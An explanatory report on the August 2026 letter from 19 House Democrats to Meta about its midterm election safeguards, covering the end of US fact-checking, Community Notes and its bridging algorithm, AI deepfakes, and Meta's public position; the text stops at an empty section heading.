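# The August 2026 letter from 19 US lawmakers on Meta's election safeguards

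## The letter of 17 August 2026: its charges, its questions and its signers

On 17 August 2026, Kevin Mullin, a Democratic US representative from California, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about that November's US elections. Eighteen other House Democrats also signed the letter. They called Meta's approach "inadequate to address the threats now facing American elections" (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026). They criticised in particular the end of fact-checking in the United States, the automation of Meta's internal risk reviews and the spread of AI-made content on its platforms. They asked Zuckerberg nine questions and requested answers by 18 September.

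Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, Threads, WhatsApp and Messenger. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported that an average of 3.60 billion people a day used its apps in June, and that advertising brought in $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion in revenue. The elections at issue were the midterms, which come halfway through a president's term. On 3 November 2026 voters chose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, deciding which party would control each chamber.

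The lawmakers wrote that "tens of millions" of Americans get their political news on Facebook and Instagram. *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 US adults in the last week of August 2026. It found that 59% got news from social media at least sometimes, 40% regularly got news on Facebook, and 23% regularly got news on Instagram. Pew asked about news of every kind, so the survey does not show how many people get political news there, but 40% of adults is roughly 100 million people, which makes the lawmakers' estimate look cautious.

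### The charges

The lawmakers began with Meta's January 2025 announcement that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States. Meta had started the programme in 2016, amid concern about the platform's effect on that year's election, and more than 90 outside organisations had reviewed posts for accuracy. The lawmakers contrasted the decision to end it with Zuckerberg's description of the programme to Congress in March 2021 as "industry-leading". They also noted reports that Meta still works with fact-checkers in other countries, even though it removed the safeguard for American users ahead of a major election.

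The lawmakers turned next to content enforcement, the work of finding and removing material that breaks Meta's rules. When Meta ended fact-checking, it also cut back the automated systems that scan posts for violations, and Zuckerberg conceded at the time that the company would catch "less bad stuff". Meta replaced fact-checking with Community Notes, which users write and rate to add context to a post. The lawmakers objected that a note leaves the post in circulation. They wrote that Meta used to remove flagged posts or down-rank them so that fewer people saw them, but that checking now falls on users, who may lack the time or expertise.

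The lawmakers' evidence of harm on this point is about hate speech, not voting. They cited a November 2025 report by Eva Roytburg in *Fortune* on white-supremacist propaganda and Holocaust-denial clips on Instagram Reels, the app's short-video feed. Some of the clips drew millions of views before Meta slowed their spread. The lawmakers tied this to elections by arguing that such material drives the communities it targets out of public debate. That is plausible, and they noted that Meta acknowledges the effect in its own hate speech standards. But the fact that the clips spread after the cutback does not show that the cutback let them through. The lawmakers gave no figure for similar clips before January 2025, and without one nobody can tell how much changed.

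The third charge concerns risk review, Meta's internal check of new products, features and algorithm changes for privacy and safety risks before launch. In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. The lawmakers took this to mean that an AI system could approve changes to what people see in their feeds, which human privacy and safety teams once had to review. They added that current and former employees doubted whether AI could make such judgements. The lawmakers wrote only that reviews "could" be automated and that changes "could" go live with fewer people able to object. They did not name a change that had passed an automated review and harmed an election.

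They were more concrete about AI-made content, and gave these cases:

- "Emily Hart", a conservative influencer who did not exist. EJ Dickson reported in *WIRED* in April 2026 that a 22-year-old medical student in India had made her with AI tools. The account spread anti-abortion and anti-immigration views and drew millions of views before Instagram removed it for fraudulent activity.
- Deepfakes, meaning realistic media made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen, in the Senate races in Texas and Georgia. One was an ad with a fabricated video of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, talking to the camera. The lawmakers relied here on a Reuters report by Joseph Ax and Helen Coster from March 2026.
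- A fake news bulletin in Ireland, days before the presidential election of October 2025, in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw and viewers heard that the vote was off. Jake Liggett had covered it for the BBC.

These cases differ in kind. *WIRED* called the maker of Emily Hart a scammer in its headline and said he used her to "grift" men, which suggests that he used politics to attract them but was after money. The Talarico video was an advertisement, so Meta's rules for paid political content would apply if it ran on Meta's platforms. Only the Irish video was a direct attempt to mislead people about whether an election was taking place. The lawmakers did not say which platforms the Texas, Georgia and Irish deepfakes had circulated on. Together the cases are good evidence that deceptive political media has become cheap to produce, but weaker evidence that Meta in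 particular failed to stop it.

Before asking their questions, the lawmakers credited Meta with thousands of well-paid jobs and with past leadership in protecting elections. They recalled that in earlier cycles the company had invited legislators to its offices in Menlo Park, California, to see its election "war rooms", and they judged that effort "both substantial and effective". This praise supports their complaint because they hold Meta in 2026 to the standard of its own earlier practice.

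### The nine questions

In the order of the letter, the lawmakers asked:

1. How do the staff and budget of Meta's election integrity teams in 2026 compare with 2020 and 2024, counting only people and money devoted to US elections?
2. What rules and enforcement apply to AI-made political content outside advertising, such as deepfake videos of candidates, synthetic audio of officials and impersonation accounts? How long does removal take on average on Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp?
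3. Must influencers and others who take money to spread political content disclose the payment and where it came from?
4. Must advertisers disclose AI-generated sound or images in a political ad when these would mislead a user?
5. Do state and local election officials have a dedicated channel for reporting misleading content about voting? If so, who staffs it, and how quickly has Meta responded in 2025 and 2026?
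6. How does Meta enforce Facebook's "real-name" policy, what verification does it require, and how does it keep malicious bot accounts off Instagram and Threads?
7. What must unpaid Facebook Pages, and pages that third parties run on Meta's other platforms, disclose about who controls them? Does Meta verify it?
8. What measurable effect has Community Notes had since January 2025, and how does the volume of misinformation flagged through it compare with the fact-checking programme?
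9. How much content has Meta taken down for breaking its guidelines since January 2025, compared with 2024 and 2023, by platform and by year?

The nine questions do not closely match the charges. None is about automated risk review, although the lawmakers named it as one of their main reasons for calling Meta's approach inadequate. Paid influencers, the reporting channel for election officials and the control of Pages first come up in the questions. The lawmakers asked for information, which a letter of this kind does not by itself oblige a company to supply. They did not ask Meta to bring back fact-checking or change any policy.

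Some of that information was already public. Meta had said in February, for instance, that political advertisers must disclose AI use "in certain cases", which partly answers question 4. The valuable answers would have been the numbers that only Meta holds: election staff, removal times and response times to officials. Even those would need careful interpretation. If the total in question 9 had fallen since 2024, the cause could be weaker enforcement, narrower rules or fewer violations, and the count alone would not show which.

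The deadline of Friday 18 September gave Meta about a month to reply and left the lawmakers a little over six weeks before the vote to use whatever they learned.

### The signers

All 19 signers were House Democrats, and their party was then in the minority in the chamber. They came from twelve states:

| State | Signers |
| --- | --- |
| California | Kevin Mullin, Nancy Pelosi, Lateefah Simon |
| New York | Joseph D. Morelle, Dan Goldman, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez |
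| Arizona | Yassamin Ansari, Adelita S. Grijalva |
| Michigan | Debbie Dingell, Shri Thanedar |
| Texas | Greg Casar, Sylvia R. Garcia |
| Alabama | Terri A. Sewell |
| Georgia | Nikema Williams |
| North Carolina | Valerie P. Foushee |
| Pennsylvania | Madeleine Dean |
| Rhode Island | Seth Magaziner |
| Virginia | Donald S. Beyer Jr. |
| Washington | Adam Smith |

Meta has its headquarters in Mullin's district. He is not Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, who was involved in a separate election dispute in early September concerning Zuckerberg's money (*Mullin asks DOJ to review voter data sharing*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Morelle's name gives the letter some institutional authority. *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* (McLaughlin, 2026) described him as one of two Democrats tasked with overseeing federal elections.

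The subject interests both parties, though no Republican signed the letter. Dingell had also written to Zuckerberg with August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, about fraudulent deepfake political ads on Facebook. The two cited an investigation that had traced nearly 150,000 ads, worth almost $49 million over seven years, to deceptive advertisers, according to *Dingell, Pfluger Press Meta About Deepfake Political Advertisements*, from Dingell's office. The parties may find it easier to agree on fraud in paid ads than on the end of fact-checking.

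Other lawmakers and a nonprofit also raised the alarm that year. In March Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged social media and AI firms to act against deepfakes (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*). Verified Voting, a nonprofit that works on election technology, complained in its own letter that several platforms had rolled back election programmes and were relying on community notes instead of fact-checking, labels or removal. Two months after Mullin's letter and two weeks before the vote, senior Democrats on intelligence and election oversight pressed tech firms again (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*).

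### The press release, the coverage and a likely misreading

Accounts of the letter differ on small points, and most of the differences come from the accompanying press release, *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026). Mullin's staff wrote in the release that he was leading "a coalition of 18 lawmakers". That count excludes Mullin, who brings the total to 19.

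The release includes two claims that are not in the letter. The first is that over 53% of US adults get news from social media, which matches Pew's figure for 2025; the 2026 figure, 59%, was not published until October. The second is that within the previous month Meta had launched an AI tool for making deepfakes from users' likenesses without their consent, and had then had to withdraw it. It is odd that the lawmakers left this out of the letter, since it would have been their most recent example. One footnote gives May 2026 as the date the drafters last looked at a Meta policy page, so much of the letter may be older than the tool.

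The fullest press report came from KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Jackson (2026), in *Bay Area Lawmakers Call Meta’s Content Moderation ‘Inadequate’ Ahead of 2026 Midterms*, wrote that Mullin sent the letter on Tuesday, which would be 18 August, though it is dated Monday. She also spoke to Aisha Wahab, a California state senator who was planning a complaint to the Federal Election Commission about suspicious accounts in a local congressional race. Wahab said campaigns could not be expected to identify coordinated fake accounts themselves: "That is Meta's job." Daniel Kreiss, who studies political communication at the University of North Carolina, said AI had made it cheaper to produce political videos and aim them at key groups of voters.

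Coverage outside the United States could easily mislead readers into thinking that the lawmakers objected to AI deciding which posts stay up. IANS, an Indian news agency, reported on 18 August that the lawmakers had warned of Meta's "growing reliance on artificial intelligence", and the Indian newspaper Deshbandhu (2026) used the same phrase in Hindi in the summary of its report on the letter.

The lawmakers' complaint about reliance on AI concerns the review of product changes before launch. They regarded Meta's cutback in automated enforcement on posts as a loss, and they did not discuss its 2026 move to judging posts with large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text. It is consistent to want more automation for posts and less for product reviews. Facebook and Instagram carry far more posts than any staff could read, so scanning them requires machines. Changes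 to a ranking algorithm are far fewer, and a single bad one can affect every user's feed.

### Meta's public position

Meta (2026) had published its plan for the midterms six months earlier, on 19 February. The plan put political advertising first. Anyone who runs ads about elections, politics or social issues must go through an authorisation process and show who paid, and Meta keeps the ads in a public library for seven years. Meta would block new political ads in the last week of the campaign because there might be no time to contest new claims. Advertisers must disclose AI use in certain cases, and under an update of 1 June, Meta adds information to ads it detects were made with outside AI tools. For organic content, meaning posts that nobody paid Meta to distribute, the company relies on an "AI info" label, which it applies when a user declares AI use or Meta detects it, partly through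 C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file. Users must declare AI use in photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio. Meta also promised to direct people to official voting information, remove false statements about when, where and how to vote, and run an Election Operations Center for monitoring in real time. It said that since 2017 it had removed 200 networks of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for fake accounts that work together to hide who is behind them.

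The lawmakers described Meta's 2026 policies as focused "largely on paid political advertising". That is a fair description of the policies' emphasis, but it omits the labelling rule for organic content. In a footnote, the lawmakers cited a summary of the plan on the trade site Social Media Today, not Meta's own page. They identified a gap in what happens after a post is labelled. For organic posts, the plan requires disclosure and says Meta may penalise users who don't comply, but it has no general rule that Meta will remove deceptive deepfakes of candidates and no target for how quickly Meta acts.

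The plan does not answer question 1 either. Meta said it had spent more than $30 billion on safety and security over a decade, a total that includes elections but does not list them separately. Meta counted 75,472 employees at the end of June, including about 8,000 affected by cuts in May, and 66,775 at the end of September, 15% fewer than a year before, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. These figures do not show how many people worked on the midterms.

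Meta did not respond when KQED asked for comment on the letter, and no public reply to the nine questions has come to light. In mid-October, the home page of Rep. Kevin Mullin's office listed six news items, the oldest from 24 September, and none was about an answer from Meta. One was a complaint about a "dismissive" response from the National Archives on another matter, so Mullin's staff do publicise replies they dislike. This is weak evidence that Meta did not answer, because an item posted around the deadline could have dropped off the list by then, and Meta may have answered Mullin privately.

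## How Meta's fact-checking programme worked and why it ended in the United States

Meta, then called Facebook, began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016, a month after the US presidential election. One of its first partners was PolitiFact, a fact-checking site owned by the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit. In 2018 the company expanded the programme to more countries, and to photos and videos as well as links, according to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018).

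The lawmakers' figure of more than 90 partner organisations is worldwide. For the 2024 elections Meta listed nearly 100 partners around the world but only 11 in the United States, seven of which covered Spanish-language content. Catalanello and Sanders (2025) reported for PolitiFact that Meta had 10 American partners by January 2025. Meta said it had contributed more than $100 million since 2016 to programmes supporting its fact-checking. Its 2024 fact sheet gives only a total for all safety and security work, which was more than $20 billion since 2016.

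In the same fact sheet, Meta still called its fact-checking network "industry-leading", the phrase Zuckerberg had used to Congress in March 2021. He had also called the programme "unprecedented", according to the letter from Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, which based this on a Nieman Lab article by Alexios Mantzarlis.

### The path of a post

In the first week of January 2025, PolitiFact checked a Threads post claiming that "22 states will not be certifying the election" and rated it False. Meta's published rules describe how the programme handled posts like this.

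Meta's software first looked for likely misinformation, using signals such as how fast a post was spreading, how many users had reported it as false and whether commenters expressed disbelief. During major news events, including elections, it also searched by keyword. Meta could temporarily show a suspect post lower in the feed before anyone had reviewed it, according to the company's *How fact-checking works*, which describes the version of the programme that still runs outside the United States.

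The fact-checkers then decided what to check. They could pick from the posts that Meta had surfaced or find their own, and they applied their own editorial standards. They might call sources, consult public data or work out where an image came from. At the end they published an article and gave the post one of six ratings, which Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* defines. Each rating had its own consequences:

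| Rating | What it covered | What Meta did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False | Claims with no basis in fact, fake quotes, real footage presented as proof of an unrelated event | Label, steep down-ranking, no recommendations, no use in ads |
| Altered | Images, audio or video edited or made with AI in a way that could mislead | The same as for False |
| Partly False | Some factual errors, or a mix of true and false claims | Label, milder down-ranking, no recommendations, no use in ads |
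| Missing Context | Content that implies a false claim without stating it | Label, no recommendations, no use in ads, generally no down-ranking |
| Satire | Irony or exaggeration that a reasonable user might not spot at once | No label or penalty; on Facebook, a link to the fact-checker's article |
| True | No inaccurate or misleading information | The same as for Satire |

Anyone who tried to share a labelled post saw a pop-up with the fact-checker's article, and Meta notified people who had already shared the post. The person who posted it could appeal to the fact-checker or correct the post. American users could turn off the down-ranking in their own feeds, where labelled posts then kept their place but still carried the label.

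Accounts that repeatedly posted content rated False or Altered faced penalties for 90 days. Meta ranked all their posts lower and stopped recommending them. Penalised pages, groups and websites also could not advertise or earn money, according to Meta (2024).

Meta's software also looked for posts identical or nearly identical to ones that fact-checkers had rated and gave them the same label, so one fact-check could lead to labels on a very large number of posts. In the European Union, where the programme continues, Meta labelled 49.34 million pieces of content in 2025, according to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). Mündges, who coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, thinks this copying of labels is the most likely reason for the volume. Meta generally did not label posts that made a similar claim in different words,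 because a small change of wording can make a false claim true. Someone who rewrote a hoax could therefore avoid the label until a fact-checker reviewed the new version.

Politicians' speech was largely exempt from fact-checking. Meta would demote an ordinary user's false claim about certifying the vote but leave the same claim alone if a candidate made it. The lawmakers did not mention this large gap in an election safeguard. Fact-checkers also could not give the Altered rating to media that carried one of Meta's AI labels, although they could still rate a separate false claim in the same post.

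### Whether fact-checked posts came down

Fact-checkers could not remove content. In November 2024, while the US programme was still running, Meta stated in its rules, "We don't remove content just because it was fact-checked."

The lawmakers wrote that Meta used to remove or down-rank flagged posts, meaning posts flagged by either a fact-checker or Meta's own filters. This combines two separate systems. A fact-checker's rating led to a label and, usually, down-ranking. Meta removed posts under its Community Standards, the rules on what users may post. The lawmakers' wording is defensible if "removed" refers to posts flagged by the filters and "down-ranked" to posts flagged by fact-checkers, but a reader would easily conclude that fact-checkers used to get posts taken down, which is close to what Zuckerberg accused them of.

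The lawmakers were right about what was lost when fact-checking ended. A post that a fact-checker rated False reached fewer people, whereas a Community Note does not affect a post's distribution. Meta still removes misinformation likely to interfere directly with an election, such as a wrong voting date, and it told its Oversight Board that the January 2025 changes did not affect this. The end of fact-checking mattered most for false claims that this policy does not cover. The claim about 22 states is probably one of them, since it misstates what officials would do after the vote, not how to vote.

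### Meta's reasons, and the fact-checkers' reply

Zuckerberg (2025) announced the end of the US programme in a video, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, on 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. He said it was time to return to "our roots around free expression". He said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created, especially in the United States. He also said Meta's complex moderation systems made too many mistakes. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued in a more detailed post the same day that fact-checkers' own views had influenced what they chose to check and how, and that too much legitimate political speech had been labelled and shown to fewer people.

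The argument about mistakes is the least relevant to fact-checking. Zuckerberg said that if Meta's systems "accidentally censor just 1% of posts", that would affect millions of people. The 1% was hypothetical, and he was talking about moderation in general, most of which is automated. He gave no error rate for fact-checkers.

He offered no evidence for the charge of bias, as the news site Indicator pointed out a year later, though the charge could be true. Evidence would be hard to produce. If fact-checkers rated more posts from one party's supporters as False, a count of ratings would not show whether the fact-checkers were looking harder at that side or that side was posting more falsehoods. Meta had earlier published a survey of people who had seen its warning screens, in which 63% thought Meta applied them fairly and 74% thought they saw the right number of labels or were open to seeing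 more. These figures date from 2021 or before and are not broken down by party, so conservatives may still have deeply distrusted the programme. Even so, the results cast doubt on the claim that the programme destroyed more trust than it created.

Kaplan's complaint about legitimate speech is better supported. The definition of Partly False included opinions based on false information, and Meta's example was a post that argued for a policy change using several claims, one of them provably false. Much ordinary political argument fits that description. But Meta wrote the definition, and it could have narrowed the rating, or kept the labels and stopped down-ranking posts, without ending the programme.

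Fact-checkers made much the same point in reply. "Facts are not censorship," said Neil Brown, the president of Poynter, who added that Meta "always held the cards". The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies fact-checkers and is also part of Poynter, rejected the claim that the programme was a "tool to censor", because Meta ultimately decided what to do with flagged posts, according to Context's *Meta drops fact checkers in US*. Meta did have the final say, but the partners knew that a False rating would cut a post's reach, so their choice of what to check affected what Americans saw.

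Many people suspected that Meta's motive was political self-interest. Trump had threatened the year before to send Zuckerberg to prison. When a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to those threats, Trump answered, "Probably, yeah," though he was only guessing. The scholarly article *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* similarly argues that Meta traded away fact-checking to win favour with right-wing politicians. The timing fits, and Zuckerberg himself called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point" towards speech, but he might have said the same if he had sincerely changed his mind.

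Meta began testing Community Notes in the United States in March 2025. About three weeks later, it began publishing notes and shut down the old programme, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Kaplan announced that there would be "no new fact checks and no fact checkers", as quoted in Mezha's *Meta officially abandons fact-checking practices in the US*. The midterms were therefore the first national elections since 2016 in which Meta had no American fact-checking partners.

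### Whether the labels worked

Warning labels can work even if fact-checkers choose claims unfairly, and the best evidence of their effect comes from experiments. In September 2024, Cameron Martel and David Rand published a pooled analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* of 21 experiments with 14,133 participants in total. Participants viewed true and false news posts after being randomly assigned to see either no labels or warning labels on most of the false posts. On average, labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%.

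Labels also worked, though less well, on the people Zuckerberg had in mind, who think fact-checkers are biased. Among participants who distrusted fact-checkers, belief fell by nearly 13% and sharing by 17%, roughly half to two-thirds of the average effect. Catalanello and Sanders cited these figures in their report on Meta's decision.

These are relative reductions, measured in surveys where the label was already on the post when participants first saw it. On Facebook, a post could circulate for hours or days before a fact-checker finished an article, and most false posts were never fact-checked. The experiments are good evidence that a label changes how people judge the post it is on, but much weaker evidence of how far the whole programme reduced false belief among Americans.

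A working paper led by researchers at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, examined 944 false or misleading stories considered by AFP Factuel, the fact-checking unit of the French news agency AFP. One of the researchers worked there as a fact-checker for 18 months from December 2021 and collected the data. The researchers compared the stories that AFP checked with similar ones that it dropped, for instance because nobody had time or the evidence was inconclusive. Fact-checking reduced a story's later reach on Facebook, Indicator reported. Part of the reduction may have come from users' own behaviour rather than Meta's down-ranking.

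The study was not a randomised trial, and stories that fact-checkers drop for lack of proof may be less blatant falsehoods and may spread differently for that reason. It was also set in France, and the Indicator journalist who reported the result disclosed that he had helped to start Meta's programme. But unlike the experiments, the paper is based on real posts on the real platform. If users hold back once they see a fact-check, Meta could have given up down-ranking, the part it found most objectionable, and kept some of the benefit.

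### Fact-checking outside the United States

Meta still runs the programme outside the United States. It covered about 119 countries at the time of the US announcement. Meta has since renewed many of its contracts to the end of 2026, often for significantly less money, and it is unclear what will happen to them in 2027.

Meta gave the first firm sign of a wider retreat on 9 September 2026, three weeks after the lawmakers' letter, when it began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, from Mexico to Argentina. The test did not include Brazil, Meta's largest market in the region. During the test, nobody outside the pilot can see the notes, and fact-checking continues. Once Meta is confident that the notes work well, it plans to publish them and begin "transitioning away from our third-party fact checking program", according to its *Community Notes*. Meta announced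 no changes for other countries.

Meta had already asked the Oversight Board, a body it funds to review its moderation decisions, which countries to leave out when it took Community Notes abroad. The Board agreed to consider the question in November 2025 and answered in March 2026. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* advised Meta to leave out, at least at first, countries with repressive governments, a history of large disinformation networks, a continuing crisis or conflict, or persistent obstacles to internet access. It also advised against introducing notes before or during a major election where political institutions are at serious risk and Meta's safeguards are insufficient. The Board reasoned that a system built on agreement among users relies on those users being independent, acting in good faith and being able to take part safely.

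The Board's March opinion made no recommendation on whether to keep fact-checking, and Meta had not asked it to compare fact-checking with notes. The Board did express "serious doubts" that notes could deal with harmful misinformation, because they appear late and in small numbers. It did not evaluate how notes had performed in the United States, since Meta had given it only some high-level figures in confidence. Press reports made the opinion sound more decisive about fact-checking than it was. The Buenos Aires Times, for instance, reported that the Board had warned that notes were not an adequate replacement outside the United States.

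The Board took a clear position only after the Latin American test began. In a statement of 10 September, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) urged Meta "not to consider community notes a direct replacement for factchecking". They asked Meta to judge each country on its own risks and to review the American results, and release data on them, before expanding. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, Meta had promised in June to update the Board on any criteria it was considering, but the co-chairs said they had yet to receive the first report. They also pointed out that Meta had told them notes and fact-checking served distinct purposes. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to phase out fact-checking once notes work.

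Fact-checkers objected too. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026), the IFCN said that Meta was testing notes in the kind of country the Board had warned about, and named Nicaragua, El Salvador, Ecuador and Venezuela. Many of these critics have a financial interest, including AFP, a paid partner of Meta whose news director argued that the two systems should go "hand in hand". His main argument was that contributors need reliable reporting to cite, and that some of it comes from the fact-checkers Meta would stop paying. That argument does not depend on AFP's financial interest, and the Board had also observed that notes often rely on fact-checking.

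The American decision also affects users elsewhere. According to Mündges, Meta discourages fact-checkers in other countries from labelling posts by foreign publishers, and users abroad cannot see the notes that Americans write. A false story from a US publisher can therefore circulate in Europe or Latin America without a label or a note.

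## How Community Notes works and what it did in the 2026 campaign

Community Notes is Meta's replacement for fact-checking in the United States. The idea came from Twitter, now X, which started testing it in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Meta runs its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and its plan for the midterms includes a section on it.

### From sign-up to published note

Under the rules Meta updated in September 2026, a Threads post repeating the false claim that 22 states would not certify an election would get a correction only if other users wrote one and enough of them agreed on it.

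Those users, called contributors, must be over 18 and based in the United States, with an account in good standing that is more than six months old. They also need a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Meta admits them gradually and at random from a waiting list, and it told the Oversight Board that this helps protect against groups that join to target particular posts. Anyone else can use the menu on a post to request a note, and contributors see these requests in a separate feed.

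Most public posts can receive notes, including opinions and posts by Meta's executives or by politicians, whom fact-checkers were mostly not allowed to check. Ads, private posts and messages cannot. If a campaign ran the fabricated video of James Talarico as an ad, for instance, nobody could have attached a note to it.

A note can be up to 500 characters long and must link to a source. Other contributors see it in a rating feed, without its author's name, and mark it "helpful" or "not helpful". They can also give reasons, such as whether its language is neutral. A contributor's first ten ratings don't count. The feed favours notes on recent and widely viewed posts, but Meta told the Board that the feed doesn't take into account whether a post is political and has no way to mark one as urgent. Notes on a hoax about certifying the vote therefore get no priority over notes on other posts that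 are popular that day.

Meta publishes a note once enough contributors who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. The note appears at the bottom of the post and any reshares, and Meta notifies some people who had already reposted or commented on the claim. Meta adds the note to identical or nearly identical posts in the same app only if contributors agree that it fits them.

The person who wrote the post cannot remove the note but can ask other contributors to review it. Meta was still considering whether to allow such requests when the Board reported in March 2026. New ratings can take the note down or bring it back for two weeks after publication, and then its status locks.

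A note does not lower a post's ranking or penalize the account that posted it, so it can slow the spread of a false claim only by changing what readers think of the claim.

### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

The bridging algorithm is meant to stop the larger political camp from putting its own notes on its opponents' posts, which it could do if Meta published whatever notes most raters liked. Meta told the Oversight Board that it built its system from X's open-source code. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues described the original version in *Birdwatch* (2022), when they worked at Twitter.

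They treated each rating as a number, 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful, and predicted it like this:

predicted rating = baseline + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The baseline reflects how readily people in general rate notes as helpful. The rater intercept is higher for people who rate generously. The two factors represent viewpoint. The model predicts a better rating when the rater's and note's factors have the same sign, and a worse one when the signs differ. The note intercept is the helpfulness that generosity and shared viewpoint don't explain. Twitter published a note if its intercept was at least 0.40.

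In a simple example, the past ratings of 20 raters place 16 on the left, with a factor of −1, and four on the right, with a factor of +1. The baseline is 0.2 and every rater intercept is zero. All 16 left-leaning raters like Note A, and all four right-leaning raters reject it. Three-quarters of each side like Note B.

| | Note A: liked by one side | Note B: liked by both sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
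| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 16 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All raters who found it helpful | 80% | 75% |
| Note factor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Outcome at a threshold of 0.40 | Not published | Published |

The model predicts a rating for Note A of 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 from raters on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 from raters on the right, which matches the actual ratings. It predicts 0.2 + 0.55 = 0.75 for Note B from all raters. Note A would win a simple vote by 80% to 75%, but much of its support comes from raters who share its viewpoint, so only Note B passes the threshold.

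If the four raters on the right had never seen Note A, the ratings alone could not show whether the left liked it for its quality or for its politics. The model resolves this with a penalty on large values, five times heavier for intercepts than for factors. It therefore attributes most of the praise to shared viewpoint, and Note A's intercept falls to about 0.13. To get a high intercept, a note needs positive ratings from the other side, not just an absence of negative ones.

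Twitter also ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the eventual result less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many unhelpful notes. These filters removed roughly half the raters.

Meta has disclosed less about its own version. It told the Board that it combines separate measures of "helpfulness" and "consensus" into one score and publishes a note when the score passes "a certain threshold", which it did not specify. Meta has not announced any departure from X's design, and the Board found no sign that Meta's system differs in substance.

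The algorithm has no information about facts or parties. It uses only past ratings to infer who usually disagrees with whom. If contributors in some country were most divided over a football star, it would look for agreement across that divide. On X in the United States, the main divide closely follows political ideology. The algorithm cannot distinguish a true note that one party's supporters refuse to accept from Note A.

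### The notes that appeared before the vote

The best account of what the system produced during the campaign is Mantzarlis (2026), *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, published the day after the election. Mantzarlis, a journalist at Indicator, collected 6,519 notes that Meta had published on its three platforms between 4 October and 3 November. He is not a neutral judge of Community Notes, because he helped to start the programme it replaced, but he offered his dataset to Indicator's members for checking.

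Meta's public page shows only about 40 recent notes. Mantzarlis found that a data feed behind it seemed to contain every note published in the previous 24 hours, and he saved it each day for a month. The daily count ranged from 119 to 369 and averaged about 210. Meta told him it publishes 240 notes a day on average, so he probably captured most of them.

An AI model then sorted the notes by subject and classed 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as being about US politics. The share was higher on Threads and Facebook than on Instagram. Mantzarlis checked 5% of the classifications by hand and agreed with nine in ten, so the count is approximate. It averages roughly 54 political notes a day across the three platforms in the last month of a national campaign.

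Some of these notes corrected politicians, though Mantzarlis called the number on politicians' posts "relatively limited". He also found that many notes added opinions or unnecessary context rather than checking facts.

Meta might not see that as a failure. It told the Board that contributors may add context to any post where they think it would help, including posts that only express an opinion. X had a similar pattern on Election Day in 2024. In a sample that Indicator examined, only 67% of the notes that raters found helpful were on posts that made a checkable claim. One of the most heavily annotated posts was a picture of a dog, posted by JD Vance, then a candidate for vice president.

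Mantzarlis's data cover only published notes. They do not show how many notes contributors proposed, how long those notes took to appear or how many false posts never received one. Meta has most of that information and told the Board it would publish downloadable data comparable to X's, which include the text of every note, its ratings and its status over time. It had not done so by the election, and it declined to comment to Indicator on its plans.

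### Meta's own figures and the lawmakers' question

In Question 8 of the letter from Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, the lawmakers asked about the impact of Community Notes and how it compared with fact-checking. There is enough public information for a broad comparison, but very little about impact.

The programme has grown. In September 2025 Meta had more than 70,000 contributors, who had written over 15,000 notes, 6% of which raters had agreed were good enough to publish, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. That is about 900 published notes in the first five months. A year later Meta put the number of contributors at more than 1.4 million, though it did not say how many were active.

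The Buenos Aires Times reported that these contributors had produced "more than 50,000 posts", but it is unclear whether Meta was counting notes written or notes published. Published notes are more likely, because raters could hardly have approved more than 6,500 notes in October alone if only 50,000 had been written in the programme's first 17 months.

Meta told Indicator that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did with fact-checks under its US programme. It has not published the numbers behind this claim, and the result could depend on how it counts. If Meta leaves out the fact-check labels that its software copied onto near-identical posts, it could count far more notes than fact-checks even though fewer posts carry a warning. Because many notes correct nothing, twice as many labels would not mean twice as much misinformation flagged, which is what the lawmakers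 asked about.

Meta has released nothing on whether notes changed beliefs or reduced sharing, or on the proportion of views that came after a note appeared. The confidential figures it gave the Board included the number of notes and the average time to agreement. In its June 2026 reply to the Board, Meta promised to look for opportunities to share more detail but released no data. It could have answered much of question 8 from records it already held.

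### The false posts that received no note

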